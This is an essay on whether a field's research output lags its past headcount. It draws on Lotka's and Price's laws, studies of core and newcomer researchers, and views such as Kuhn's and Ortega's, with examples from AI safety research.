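# How long new researchers take to contribute insight, and what the delay implies for models of research growth

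## The claim that research output follows past headcount

The simplest assumption about research growth is that a field's output follows its current headcount, the number of people doing research in it. A less common view is that output follows the headcount of some years ago, because a small group of established researchers has most of the ideas and newcomers take years to join it. The choice between these assumptions affects how much new knowledge funders and forecasters should expect from additional researchers, and when. It matters most in fast-growing fields, where a large share of the researchers is always new.

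Take a field of 1,000 researchers that hires another 1,000 this year. When does its flow of new ideas double? If the recruits are on average as productive as the people already there, it doubles more or less at once. If they need five years before they contribute much, the flow hardly moves for five years, and a funder who checked after two would probably conclude that the money had gone to waste. Written as an equation, the second answer is

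*I*(*Y*) = *k* × *N*(*Y* − *c*)

where *I*(*Y*) is the field's output of insight in year *Y*, *N* is headcount, *k* is a constant yield per researcher and *c* is the lag in years. With *c* = 5, the output of 2026 depends on the headcount of 2021, and nobody hired since then has any effect on it. Real newcomers will not all become productive in the same year, so *c* is best read as an average.

### Where the claim comes from

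This form of the claim comes from a comment under Stephen McAleese's blog post *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022). The post estimated that about 300 technical researchers and 100 others were working full time to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, then considered how the field's output would change as it grew. An early version relied on Price's law, a rule of thumb that half of a field's contributions come from the square root of the number of contributors. A reader on LessWrong, a discussion forum that carried a copy of the post, objected that Lotka's law (the number of authors with *x* papers falls as a power of *x*) fits the data better, and McAleese rewrote the passage.

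The reader later added a point to the same comment, calling it only tangentially related. They credited porby, a pseudonymous writer on AI, with the idea that core researchers contribute much more insight than newer ones and that new researchers need a long time to become core. In porby's model, the reader wrote, output in year *Y* may be proportional to the number of researchers in year *Y* − *c*. The reader gave no value for *c* and no data. In a footnote to the post, McAleese thanks "puffymist" for the advice about Lotka's law, so the reader is almost certainly puffymist.

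The evidence that the idea came from porby is weaker. The comment cites a long 2022 essay in which porby argued that strong AI is likely to arrive soon, but it quotes no passage. Porby also wrote in that essay that talented newcomers to machine learning can contribute within months, which seems to conflict with the idea. Both could be true, since a person might make a first contribution quickly and still take years to reach the core, but that explanation doesn't come from the sources. It is safer to credit the equation to puffymist and treat porby's authorship of the idea behind it as unconfirmed.

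The claim started as an aside, with no study behind it. That is not evidence against the claim, but any support for it has to come from elsewhere.

### Concentration, delay and lagged output

The comment runs together three statements that need separate evidence:

- Concentration: a small share of a field's researchers produces most of its insight.
- Delay: a person takes years to get from entering a field to a first substantial contribution.
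- Lagged output: the field's total output trails its headcount by *c* years.

Research output can be very unequal across researchers and still keep pace with headcount, as McAleese's calculation shows. Under Lotka's law, the number of authors with *X* posts is *C*/*X*ⁿ, where *C* is the number of authors with a single post. For the Alignment Forum, a site for technical AI safety writing, *C* was about 80 over six months and *n* about 2.3, which gives roughly 80 people with one post, 16 with two and 6 with three. Doubling *C* doubles the size of every group, and so doubles the total number of posts. But the calculation assumes that a bigger field has the same mix of people as a smaller one, and it does not include time, so it is not evidence that newcomers are productive straight away.

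Data on careers suggest something similar. *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) found that each work in a career is equally likely to be its biggest hit, but that people differ greatly in how large their hits are. *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers* (2026) summarises the matching result for about 2,900 physicists, that the success of each work is luck multiplied by a stable personal factor. It also warns against reading that factor as ability, because early luck can compound. For example, applicants who narrowly win a grant later receive more than twice as much further funding as those who narrowly lose. Whatever the factor consists of, differences between people that stay the same throughout their careers produce a concentration of success without requiring any delay.

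However, this "random-impact rule" can't by itself disprove the delay, because it concerns a paper's place in the sequence of someone's papers and not directly the year it appears. Suppose a scientist publishes one paper in the first five years and nineteen in the next ten. Under the rule, the best of the twenty has only a one-in-twenty chance of falling in the first five years, which is the same pattern a long apprenticeship would produce. So the rule is evidence against the idea that each paper gets better with experience, but newcomers may still simply write few papers. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024) also found an exception to the rule when it compared the timing of scientists' most cited papers with the timing after randomly reshuffling each person's record. The rule held in every sample except the one that aligned academics by the year they got tenure, which suggests that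 the terms of a job can also shift the timing of good work.

Delay can also occur without a lag in output or a small core of contributors. In a field where everyone serves a five-year apprenticeship and then contributes equally, apprentices might have no ideas of their own but run experiments that their seniors would otherwise have to run. A larger intake would then raise output in its first year by freeing the seniors' time, even though the new apprentices would not contribute ideas for five years. If apprentices are a minority, the field also has no small core, since most members contribute equally.

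Finally, output can lag headcount even if every researcher is equally productive and nobody needs training. New staff may have good ideas in their first month and then spend three years building the instrument that tests them, or two years getting the result published. Some of this delay is routine. In *Transience and Continuance in Scientific Authorship* (1975), Price and Gürsey had to allow for people whose single burst of research appeared in two different years because of "fate and publishing time-lags".

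The equation requires a constant *k* as well as concentration and delay, so the same proportion of each year's intake must join the core. That proportion would fall if a field doubled its junior posts without adding permanent ones, or doubled its intake by accepting weaker applicants. In either case, the extra output would still arrive late, but there would be less of it than the equation predicts.

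### Who is core and who is new

A core researcher, or established researcher, is someone established in a field who contributes to it repeatedly. A newcomer is someone in their first years in a field, whether new to research or arriving from another subject. Both groups are hard to count, and people who have tried have used quite different rules.

Price and Gürsey followed all 506 authors whose names fell in a short slice of the alphabet through the annual indexes of the scientific literature from 1964 to 1970. They called people who appeared in a single year transients and people who kept reappearing continuants. Nineteen authors published in all seven years. They describe this core as 20% of those publishing because 96 of the sampled authors published in 1964, but the nineteen are under 4% of all 506. Much of the disagreement over how small a field's core is results from this choice of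 denominator.

Ioannidis, Boyack and Klavans (2014), in *Estimates of the Continuously Publishing Core in the Scientific Workforce*, applied a similar test to the whole of Scopus, a large database of scientific publications. They defined the core as people who published in every year from 1996 to 2011, a group of 150,608 out of about 15 million, or just under 1%. Members of this core were authors on 41.7% of all papers and on 87.1% of the papers with more than 1,000 citations. These figures support the view that established researchers produce most of the insight less strongly than they appear to. The definition excludes newcomers, since even someone who published a first paper in 1997 and never missed a year afterwards could not qualify. It is also sensitive to small changes, and requiring one paper every two years instead of every year triples the size of the group. Finally, a paper counts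 as the core's if any one of its authors belongs to the core, which will be the case for most work that a doctoral student does with an established supervisor, so the 87.1% does not show who had the ideas.

Other studies define core authors only by a minimum number of papers. *Global trends and thematic evolution in online consultation with digital health technologies*, a survey of 2,426 publications on remote medical care, counts anyone with three or more of them as a core author, which gives 309 people out of 14,660. A productive doctoral student could meet this threshold within a year. The sixteen-year rule combines concentration of output with time, while a paper count measures only concentration, so a finding about "the core" under one definition does not carry over to the other.

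Another complication is that most newcomers leave. In Price and Gürsey's preferred model, two thirds of the people who publish for the first time are transients, and one third join the continuing community. Price and Gürsey describe recruitment as having two stages, with the first paper "only a first step". The delay before new researchers contribute insight therefore describes only the minority who stay. A study that traces successful researchers back to their beginnings will measure this delay well enough, but it will miss everyone who never contributed insight.

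A newcomer's experience can also be measured in two ways. Career age is the number of years since a person's first publication anywhere, and field age is the number of years since their first publication in this field. The two are equal for someone who has only ever worked on one subject, but they often differ in fields like terrorism research, where, according to *Transient and continuant authors in a research field*, most of the growing literature comes from people who visit from another discipline, write an article or two and move on. A political scientist with thirty years of publications can have a field age of zero. If the lag comes mainly from learning how to do research at all, a field that recruits experienced people from its neighbours should see results quickly. But such recruits will start almost as far back as students do if the slow part is learning the field's particular problems.

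Headcount is hard to measure. McAleese counted full-time equivalents, so that two people working twenty hours a week make one researcher, and still got a 95% interval of 99 to 558 for technical AI safety work. Much of the argument that followed was about whom to count. One reader thought the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an academic group, had perhaps six people doing recognisable safety research. The figure in the post is 25 because it includes graduate students and interns. The difference matters here because the contribution of students and interns is in dispute, and a field with 25 researchers, six of them established, is different from a field with only six. Counting names on papers, on the other hand, leaves people out: Price and Gürsey estimated that for every 100 authors who publish in a given year, another 33 members of the continuing community publish nothing.

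### What can stand in for insight

Insight here means a new idea or result that changes what others in the field do. Nobody can count insights directly, so researchers count something else and hope that it rises and falls with the number of insights.

Paper counts are the most convenient substitute for measuring insight, and the crudest, since a routine report and a founding result each count as one. McAleese argues that more posts on the Alignment Forum need not mean faster progress, and that extra people help most when a large problem can be split into parts and worked on in parallel. The number of papers can therefore double when predicted while insight grows later or not at all.

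Citations come closer to measuring insight. *The Wisdom of Citing Scientists* (2013) distinguishes a paper's impact, its actual influence on the research around it, from its quality, meaning how well its authors did the work. Insight in the sense used here is nearer to impact, which citations are at least meant to measure. But most counts weigh every citation the same. *Measuring academic influence* (2015) repeats an earlier estimate that authors read only 20% of the works they cite. It reserves the word "influential" for a reference that inspired a new idea, method, experiment or research problem at the centre of the citing paper, which is very close to insight as defined above. Two of the best clues to such a reference were how often the citing paper mentions it and how closely the reference's title matches the citing paper's core sections. Both require the full text of the citing paper,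 whereas the career figures from Ioannidis and colleagues rest on plain counts.

*Status drives how we cite* (2020) surveyed citing authors about how much a given reference had influenced their choices, on a scale that ran from having motivated the entire project down to a paper that "would've been very similar without this reference". It concluded that status drives citation. If a well-known author's name confers status in the same way, plain citation counts will overstate the influence of core researchers and understate that of newcomers.

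Citations also take time to accumulate, which can make a lag appear where there is none. Ioannidis and colleagues counted citations through 2011 for papers published through 2011. A paper from 1997 had fourteen years to pass 1,000 citations, while a paper from 2010 had less than two. People who entered science near the end of the period could hardly have written one of the most cited papers, however good their work was.

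Prizes and honours are judged by people who know the field, which is why *Measuring academic influence* checked its own measure against fellowship of the Association for Computational Linguistics. But committees honour few people and tend to do so late, often for a body of work. Dating a contribution by the year of the award would overstate the delay by however long the committee took, so it is better to use the year of the prize-winning work. Even then, the winners are a very small and unusual sample, and it leaves out collaborators who did not share the prize.

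Technical progress, such as a falling error rate or a better yield from the same field of wheat, avoids these problems because it measures what the research achieved instead of what colleagues thought of it. However, it is measured across the whole field, so it cannot show whether a newcomer or an established researcher had the idea. It also depends on money and equipment as well as ideas, and an idea may take years to become a working product. If progress trails headcount by five years, we still have to work out how much of that time was spent training people and how much was spent building what they thought of.

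## Four views of what new researchers add to a field

How quickly a field benefits from growth depends on what its new researchers add, and writers on science give four main answers. Some think newcomers add little until they have learned good judgement from experienced colleagues. Others value newcomers because they are not attached to established ideas. A third view is that progress depends on many modest contributions, so every extra person helps. The fourth, more pessimistic view is that most extra people repeat work that others are already doing. Some writers support more than one of these views, and the historian of science Thomas Kuhn gives arguments for two that seem opposed.

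### Experience

On the experience view, the hardest part of research is choosing what to work on. A student can learn a technique in months, but learning to judge which open problems it could solve, and which of those are worth solving, takes years of attempts and advice from experienced researchers.

Thomas Kuhn, in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, described most research as work within a paradigm, an accepted framework of theories, methods and model solutions. He thought this "normal" research succeeds because scientists regularly pick problems they can solve with techniques close to the ones they have. According to *Paradigms and communities*, a summary of Kuhn's argument, young scientists enter a mature field by learning to work within its paradigm. Kuhn also argued that unexpected discoveries emerge only when a scientist's expectations about nature and instruments turn out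 to be wrong. Experience should therefore help scientists make such discoveries, because someone who doesn't yet know what an instrument ought to show may dismiss the crucial reading as noise.

Much of this judgement passes from person to person. *The problem of scientific greatness and the role of ordinary scientists* (2020) suggests that most great scientists learned to focus their thoughts through teachers and friendships with peers. *Newton hypothesis*, a post on the blog Nintil, quotes a 1972 paper in which the sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole reported that 80% of American Nobel laureates had taken their doctorates at nine universities. We would expect this concentration if judgement passes from teacher to student, but leading departments also choose the strongest applicants, so it doesn't show how much the students learned there.

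If established researchers have to teach judgement in person, their time limits how fast a field can grow. A professor who goes from two students to four has half as much time for each, so suddenly doubling the intake could lengthen the delay for every new researcher. The delay may also grow as knowledge accumulates and each generation has more to learn, an idea known as the burden of knowledge.

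Some people who credit most of a field's progress to a few researchers don't think experience made those researchers exceptional. *Newton hypothesis* quotes the physicist Lee Smolin, who estimated that perhaps two dozen visionaries were working on the deepest problems of theoretical physics, and wanted to fund them because they ignored the mainstream. It also quotes Donald Braben, who assumed that the whole twentieth century had about 300 "transformative" researchers. Braben believed that almost every serious researcher could make a great discovery at some point, but that few are ready to take the risk at any one time. A long apprenticeship might even reduce that readiness.

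### Fresh eyes

The best-known argument for newcomers comes from the physicist Max Planck. In a passage of his autobiography reproduced in *A Conservative Revolutionary*, he recalled that he couldn't get a hearing for a new result against the authority of Ostwald, Helm and Mach, even though he had a conclusive theoretical proof. He concluded that a new truth wins because "its opponents eventually die, and a new generation grows up" familiar with it, not because it convinces those opponents. Historians call this Planck's principle. In the German original, printed in Today in Science History's *Max Planck Quotes on Truth*, the opponents die out gradually and the next generation learns the truth from the outset. On this account, the young accept new ideas because they have less to unlearn, and they don't have to be cleverer than their elders.

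Kuhn credited newcomers with producing new ideas as well as accepting them. He wrote that the inventors of a new paradigm have almost always been "either very young or very new to the field whose paradigm they change". He argued that such people have little commitment to the traditional rules, so they are more likely to notice that the rules have stopped working and to think of replacements. But in a footnote he called the generalisation a cliché, said that lists of fundamental contributions gave it "impressionistic confirmation", and wrote that it "badly needs systematic investigation".

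If only Planck is right, newcomers could speed up a field without having original ideas, because they would give other people's ideas a fair hearing. If Kuhn is right, the most important ideas also come from newcomers. The "or" in Kuhn's phrase "very young or very new to the field" also implies that a recruit's time in the field matters at least as much as their total time in research.

Established researchers can also hold back an idea that someone else has already had. Kuhn tells how Lord Rayleigh, already famous, submitted a paper on some paradoxes of electrodynamics to the British Association. His name was accidentally left off, and the Association at first rejected the paper as the work of a crank. It accepted the paper, with profuse apologies, once his name was restored. An unknown author could not have got the paper accepted by adding a name. *The problem of scientific greatness* describes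 a "negative great man", someone whose influence impedes progress, and notes that more than a few physicists see Niels Bohr's effect on quantum mechanics this way. Studies of what happens to a field after a leading scientist dies test this part of the argument more directly.

Kuhn thought that resistance was also useful. Scientists keep working on the old paradigm's problems in detail because they are confident that it will eventually solve them, and he argued that only such detailed work isolates the difficulty from which a new paradigm can emerge. He also thought that most scientists can change their minds, although the time this takes varies enormously. Copernicus made few converts for almost a century after his death, but few chemists took more than a decade to decide that Lavoisier's theory fitted the data better than Priestley's. French resistance to the wave theory of light collapsed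 when Fresnel showed that there is a bright spot at the centre of a disk's shadow. Poisson, who opposed the theory, had derived this prediction from it and thought it absurd.

The argument for a newcomer's fresh perspective is therefore strongest in a field whose methods have begun to fail. While the methods still work well, a newcomer who ignores them is more likely to be mistaken than to start a scientific revolution.

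### Headcount and the Ortega hypothesis

Two separate arguments support the headcount view. One is that great discoveries depend on a lot of ordinary work. The other is that a larger field contains more exceptional people.

The Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset wrote in *The Revolt of the Masses* that experimental science had advanced largely through "men astoundingly mediocre, and even less than mediocre". He argued that much of physics and biology is "mechanical work of the mind", with methods so reliable that researchers can confine themselves to one small section of a subject, ignore the rest and still get good results, even without a rigorous understanding of why the methods work. He disapproved of this, titling the chapter "The Barbarism of Specialisation" and going on to complain that such success makes people arrogant.

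Other writers have made the same argument more kindly. *Patterns of Intellectual Influence in Scientific Research* (1970) describes a widespread picture of great scientists at the top of a pyramid of less distinguished and mostly invisible ones. *How Does Knowledge Come By?* (2017) cites a study of Polymath, an online mathematics collaboration in which a few people contributed most of the content but everyone else's small contributions were still very useful.

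The Coles named this idea the Ortega hypothesis and tested it on physics in *The Ortega Hypothesis* (1972). They took the most cited paper by each of 84 physicists and examined whose work those papers cited. According to the account in *Newton hypothesis*, physicists at the top nine departments made up 21% of the profession and received 60% of the citations. Physicists with at least one award made up 26% and received 70%. Even papers of minor significance drew disproportionately on eminent scientists. The Coles concluded that a small number of physicists produce the work that later discoveries build on, and suggested tentatively that physics could recruit fewer people without slowing down. The Spectator (1972) wrote that the Coles had "demolished" Ortega's idea.

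The Coles anticipated the objection that important papers do cite some ordinary scientists. They wrote that Murray Gell-Mann's work would be hard to replace, but that many other people could have done the work of someone he cites once. This is a good argument against the importance of any particular ordinary scientist, but a weaker one against having many of them, since a building site needs bricklayers even though each one is replaceable. To recommend a smaller profession, the Coles also needed to show that physics had more ordinary scientists than it could use. Their evidence was that 47% of the articles published in *Physical Review* in 1963 were cited at most once in 1966.

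A much larger test had the same result. Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff (2010), in *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?*, examined the references in papers published in 2003 across the life, health, physical and social sciences. They reasoned that if Ortega were right, highly cited papers and ordinary ones should cite medium-impact work equally often. But highly cited papers cited other highly cited papers more than ordinary papers did in all four areas, though the difference was much smaller in the physical and social sciences. Because researchers might simply cite whatever is already famous, the team repeated the analysis using only references to papers from 2002, which were too recent to have built up a citation record, and the results hardly changed.

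Both tests measure what successful scientists cite, but Ortega's claim was about what they need. Bornmann and colleagues acknowledge that a notable share of the references in top papers is to medium-impact work, and that nobody knows whether those papers could have been written without it. Citations also miss some of the work that a paper depends on. If a paper builds on ten earlier ones and everyone afterwards cites only that paper, the ten will look useless even if it couldn't exist without them. Hoerman and Nowicke (1995), in *Secondary and Tertiary Citing*, found that even in the literature on the Ortega hypothesis, authors had copied errors from one another's references without examining the originals.

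The second argument for headcount would hold even if Ortega were completely wrong. Even when a few people produce most of the output, doubling the headcount will double the output if the mix of people stays the same, as in McAleese's calculation. Stephen Cole came round to a similar position in Cole and Meyer (1985), *Little science, big science revisited*. Cole and Meyer counted the new assistant professors in American physics departments between 1963 and 1975, when hiring rose sharply and then fell. The proportion who published work that received at least one citation in their first three years stayed roughly constant. They concluded that the number of scientists able to contribute rises in proportion to the number who enter, and that their data did not support the 1972 suggestion that science could shrink without slowing down.

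One citation in three years is a low standard, though, and a constant share of competent physicists doesn't guarantee a constant share of exceptional ones. Derek Price had argued that the number of good scientists grows more slowly than the total number of scientists. If it grew as the square root of the total, a field that doubled from 1,000 people to 2,000 would go from about 32 good scientists to 45, a rise of 41%. This may be because the people most interested in a subject join before it has much money or prestige, leaving weaker candidates for later. But growth can also attract gifted people who would otherwise have gone elsewhere. In 1972 the Coles worried that if physics shrank, it might lose some of its brightest recruits to other careers.

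The same disagreement has come up in AI safety. *AI safety undervalues founders* argues that most smart people are outside the field, so outreach and growth seem critical for producing new research agendas. The author expects high standards for grants and advanced training programmes to deal with any fall in average quality. That would protect the quality of funded research, but grantmakers and programme staff would have more applications to read. Headcount is also easier to measure than contributions. In a discussion of *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, a commenter suggested comparing two groups of researchers by their total contributions, and the author welcomed the idea but explained that headcount was "relatively easy".

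### Crowding

In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, writing as TsviBT, argued that crowding occurs in AI research. He was replying to Carl Shulman, who had argued that advanced AI was unusually likely to arrive soon because the computing power used for machine learning was growing about four times as fast as it had for most of the field's history. Benson-Tilsen answered that this argument works only if every necessary input is growing. He thought one such input was people who do original conceptual work on the nature of intelligence, and that their number was growing much less than the number of AI researchers.

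His two reasons were that many new AI researchers are "correlated with each other" and that many concentrate on scaling up, applying and varying existing ideas. Extra people can also do little to speed up progress when nobody can start on the next idea until someone has had the one before it.

Having to make discoveries in order doesn't by itself stop extra researchers from speeding up a field, so the sequence argument depends partly on the correlation argument. Suppose a field has to make ten discoveries in order, and each takes two years on average, for a total of twenty years. If finding each one is a matter of luck, and researchers search independently with the same chance of success in any given month, then doubling their number halves the average wait for each discovery, and the whole sequence takes ten years. But the sequence still takes about twenty years if each step requires two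 years of continuous thought by one person, or if the new researchers all search where the old ones are already searching.

Benson-Tilsen does take the number of researchers into account. He suggests modelling the arrival of artificial general intelligence with a mixture of Erlang distributions, which describe how long it takes for a given number of random events to happen one after another. He would then stretch the result according to how many people are doing original AI research over time, so adding many recruits who vary existing ideas would hardly change the forecast.

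He argues that intelligent people all follow the same leads partly because many of them defer to one another. He also describes how a field can become crowded even when its shared beliefs are correct. If all the funders agree on which projects are most valuable, and each funds the top few without checking what the others have funded, those projects get too much money and the rest get none. He thought this was leaving too little money for research that would be useful only if advanced AI took decades to arrive. New researchers need funding too, so they are likely to end up on the same few projects.

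Benson-Tilsen's view conflicts with the argument for fresh eyes. Planck and Kuhn expected newcomers to be less committed to the field's established ideas, while Benson-Tilsen thinks they arrive with the same ideas as one another. Each view could be true of different people, since someone who joins a field from an unrelated subject has probably read different things from a student who chose it because it was fashionable.

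In the comments on the post, Vladimir Nesov argued that researchers can make progress without much understanding while they have plenty of new components to combine, and that AI had recently acquired many. Different people can try different combinations in parallel, so extra researchers should help more then than Benson-Tilsen expects. Nesov added that blind search becomes less productive once people have tried many experiments and no new components are appearing. The effect of crowding may therefore depend on the stage a field has reached. Benson-Tilsen later reviewed the post and wrote that he still basically agreed with all of it.

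### What happens when headcount doubles

None of these writers gives a timetable for a field that suddenly grows, but their arguments imply one. The table assumes that a field grows from 1,000 researchers to 2,000 in one year and then stays at that size. It compares how much insight the field produces each year with what the original 1,000 would have produced that year, because ideas could become easier or harder to find over twenty years for reasons unrelated to the field's growth.

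| View | Immediately | After five years | After twenty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | No gain, or a small loss while established researchers teach | A partial gain as the quickest learners mature | About double, if the usual share of recruits becomes established |
| Fresh eyes | More unorthodox ideas, most of which meet resistance | Some of those ideas win support, especially if old methods are failing | A large gain if a new paradigm has won, but the recruits now have commitments of their own |
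| Headcount | About double, apart from the time needed to finish and publish work | About double | About double |
| Crowding | A small gain and a lot of duplication | Still well below double | Still well below double, unless people spread out to different problems |

The experience and headcount views predict the same result after twenty years, so a study that compares only the beginning and end of a long period can't distinguish them. The experience and crowding views look alike in the first year, since both predict that a field's many newcomers will have contributed little by then. Results after five years are more informative, but only for someone who knows roughly how long newcomers take to mature. Disappointing results at that point suggest crowding if the usual delay is two years, but they suggest very little if it is ten.

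Paper counts would not separate the views, since people who duplicate one another's work still publish it.

The fresh-eyes view is the hardest of the four to test with a single burst of hiring, because newcomers make up half the field in the first year but almost none twenty years later if few people have joined since. A field would have to keep recruiting, or attracting people from other subjects, to maintain a steady supply of fresh eyes.

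### Where the views disagree

The disagreements come down to these questions:

1. Why does a small share of researchers produce so much of the important work? The experience view needs the answer to be years of learning. Talent or luck would leave newcomers able to contribute early.
2. How long do newcomers take to make a substantial contribution? If the answer is a year or two, the experience view gives almost the same forecasts as a simple headcount.
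3. Do newcomers have ideas that established researchers miss, and do established researchers keep those ideas out?
4. If output does follow past headcount, does the lag change how fast output grows, or only when the growth arrives?
5. When real fields grew quickly, did their output of insight keep up? Crowding implies that it fell behind and stayed behind.
6. Is AI research different? Its methods change quickly, which could make experience less valuable and shorten the delay.
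7. Would AI systems that do research need anything like a human apprenticeship, or could every new copy start with the experience of the last?

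## How concentrated research output is, and whether experience explains it

The experience view is one explanation for why a few researchers produce so much of a field's work. Under Price's law, half of the papers come from the square root of the number of authors, so 100 people would write half of the papers in a field of 10,000. Lotka's law usually predicts that a larger group writes that half. It fits the data better, but neither law shows whether prolific authors became prolific through experience.

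### Lotka's chemists

*The frequency distribution of scientific productivity* (Lotka, 1926) counted the entries for each chemist whose surname began with A or B in a ten-year index of *Chemical Abstracts*, a guide to the chemistry literature. Of the 6,891 chemists, 3,991 had one entry, 1,059 had two and 493 had three. The number with *x* papers was roughly 1/*x*² of the number with one, though the best-fitting exponent was 1.89 rather than exactly 2. The 58% of chemists with one paper wrote only about 17% of the papers.

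Lotka then repeated the count on Auerbach's tables of the history of physics, which list only outstanding contributions up to 1900, and got almost the same curve, with an exponent of 2.02. Such a list is closer to a record of insights than an index of papers is. By Lotka's figures, about 13.5% of the physicists account for half of the entries, against about 9% of the chemists, so the physics list is less concentrated. If insight were more concentrated than paper-writing, we would expect the opposite. The lists cover different subjects and periods, so this is only a rough comparison.

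Lotka credited every joint paper to its senior author. The most prolific chemist in the index, Abderhalden, had 346 entries in ten years, or one every ten or eleven days, and Lotka remarked that such totals are not one person's unassisted work. Some of the concentration in this data set, the most famous on the subject, therefore comes from crediting assistants' work to their seniors.

The curve is also least reliable for the most prolific authors, who matter most here. Lotka left out everyone with more than 30 papers when he fitted the chemistry data, because their numbers fluctuated too much. That removed only 71 chemists, but they had written about 17% of the papers. Bensman and Smolinsky (2017) criticise this truncation and Lotka's method of drawing a straight line through the logarithms of the counts, which statisticians now consider unreliable. Nicholls (1989), in *Bibliometric modeling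 processes and the empirical validity of Lotka's Law*, complained that most tests of the law could not be compared because their methods differed so much. It is safer to treat Lotka's law as a good description of the many authors with few papers than as a precise account of the prolific core.

### Why Price's law fails

Price's law fits poorly even on Lotka's own figures. It predicts that the 83 most prolific of his 6,891 chemists (83 being the square root of 6,891) wrote half the papers. They wrote about 18%, and the most prolific 600 or so wrote half.

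In 1988 Paul Nicholls tested Price's law on 50 data sets. The most prolific √*N* authors wrote well under half of the papers, and in some of the sets people with only one paper each wrote more than half. Lotka's law fit much better, with an exponent of about 2.5 in the sciences and humanities and about 3 in the social sciences. Nicholls's results were the main evidence that the LessWrong reader gave McAleese for dropping Price's law. *Price distribution. An exact formulation of Price's "square root law"* constructed a distribution that obeys the law exactly, and found no evidence that real publication counts follow it.

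*A Review of Theory and Practice in Scientometrics* (2015) nevertheless presents Price's law as a consequence of Lotka's, but the derivation needs an extra assumption that the data contradict. If Lotka's exponent is exactly 2, authors who write between one and ten papers produce about as many in total as authors who write between ten and a hundred, because the number of authors falls in proportion as their output rises. If the most prolific author has *X* papers, about half of all papers therefore come from people with more than √*X* each. There are about *C*/√*X* such people, where *C* is the number of one-paper authors. This equals √*C* only if *X* is about as large as *C*. In chemistry, that would have required someone with around 4,000 papers in ten years, but Abderhalden had 346 and the next chemist had 114.

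Price's law also has the strange implication that the top authors must each write more papers as their field grows. If authors average three papers each, the top 100 in a field of 10,000 must write 150 papers each, and the top 1,000 in a field of a million must write 1,500 each. Anyone who forecasts with the law is assuming that top authors become ten times as prolific because their field is a hundred times as large.

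### What happens when the number of authors doubles

In McAleese's Alignment Forum example, with 80 one-post authors and an exponent of 2.3, the people with one, two and three posts contribute 80, 32 and 18 posts. The total depends on where the series stops. Under the formula, only about one person would have 24 posts or more, and stopping there gives roughly 212 posts. Doubling the number of one-post authors doubles this total to about 425, because *C* multiplies every term in the series.

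But a larger field is also more likely to contain somebody extraordinarily prolific. With 160 one-post authors, the formula predicts only one person beyond about 41 posts, up from 24. Extending the series to 41 gives about 455 posts, 7% more than twice the original total. For exponents above 2, this excess shrinks as the field grows, because the terms of the series become small quickly. At exactly 2, total output keeps growing slightly faster than headcount indefinitely.

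Whether the top author's count grows with the field is an empirical question. *Knowledge epidemics and population dynamics models for describing idea diffusion* (2012) treats the maximum as a separate parameter, alongside the exponent and the share of authors with the fewest papers. If the hours in a day set the maximum, a bigger field cannot raise it. John Wentworth was an outlier at the prolific end of McAleese's chart, so the curve described the top of that field poorly too.

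A change in the exponent would matter more. Suppose the field doubles its one-post authors but the newcomers are less likely to write a second or third post, so that the exponent rises from 2.3 to 2.6. With the maximum still at 24, the number of authors rises by about 83% but the number of posts by only 54%. Lotka's law allows this because it describes a field at only one size.

### Unequal totals among equally productive people

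Researchers can have very unequal publication totals even if they are all equally productive. Suppose everyone in a field publishes at the same constant yearly rate, the field has always grown at a steady rate *g*, and nobody leaves. For every person who joins this year, e^(−*gt*) people joined *t* years ago, so time in the field follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1/*g* years.

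Take the fraction *p* of researchers who have been there longest. All of them have served at least −ln *p*/*g* years. An exponential distribution has no memory, so beyond that threshold they average another 1/*g* years. Their average service is therefore (1 − ln *p*) times the average for the whole field, and because papers are proportional to years, their share of all papers to date is

*p* × (1 − ln *p*)

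For the longest-serving fifth, this is 0.2 × (1 − ln 0.2), or about 52%. The growth rate has dropped out of the formula, so the result is the same whether a field doubles every three years or every thirty.

McAleese estimated that the number of technical AI safety researchers had been growing by 28% a year. In a field that had always grown at that rate, the longest-serving fifth of researchers would have more than about six and a half years' experience, and half of all researchers would have arrived within the past 2.8 years. If everyone published at the same rate, that newer half would be writing half of this year's papers but would have written only 15% of the field's papers to date, so somebody who looked only at the totals might conclude that newcomers contribute very little. Lifetime totals cannot show that experience raises productivity, because more experienced people have also had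 more time to publish.

Time alone doesn't account for everything, though. This table compares the example with Lotka's chemists.

| Most prolific share of authors | Share of papers if everyone is equally productive | Share of papers among Lotka's chemists |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 16% |
| 10% | 33% | 53% |
| 20% | 52% | 67% |
| 50% | 85% | 85% |

The example fits the broad division between more and less prolific authors well, but it fits the top 1% poorly. Lotka's index also covers only ten years, so thirty years of steady work can't explain any of the high totals in it. The chemists must have published at very different yearly rates.

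Such differences can arise if output compounds, so that each paper makes the next more likely. *Knowledge epidemics* derives a law like Lotka's by averaging such a process over exponentially distributed times. The compounding could come from experience, if each project teaches a researcher how to do the next one faster. It could also come from reputation, since a well-known author attracts money and students. Price attributed Lotka's law to cumulative advantage, in which success attracts more success. Lotka had warned that the shape of the curve is almost no help in working out what produces it.

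### Telling experience from ability

If experience explains the core's output, today's newcomers will match it once they have as much experience. Ability here means lasting differences between people that exist when they start. If ability explains the output, most newcomers will never match it, but the able ones are already contributing.

Comparing senior researchers with junior ones doesn't isolate the effect of experience, because some people leave. Suppose half of a field's recruits write five papers a year, and the other half write one and leave after three years. Newcomers then average three papers a year and established researchers average five, although nobody has improved. A second field could have the same averages if all its recruits started at three papers a year, stayed, and learned to write five. An extra 100 recruits would at first add 300 papers a year to either field. After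 three years, they would add 250 a year to the first field and 500 to the second. The obvious remedy is to follow the same people through their careers.

In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016) studied 2,887 physicists whose publication records spanned at least 20 years. They identified each physicist's most cited paper, counting citations ten years after publication. That paper was equally likely to be anywhere in the sequence of the physicist's papers, a pattern known as the random-impact rule. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper, and John Fenn did his prize-winning work late, after Yale had forced him to retire.

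Most of the physicists did publish their most cited paper within 20 years of their first, but this peak came from how many papers they wrote at each stage rather than from changes in the papers' quality. Sinatra and colleagues kept the date of every paper, shuffled the citations at random within each career, and found the same peak. The rule also held when they removed every paper with more than one author, which weakens the objection that credit for newcomers' highly cited early papers belongs to their supervisors.

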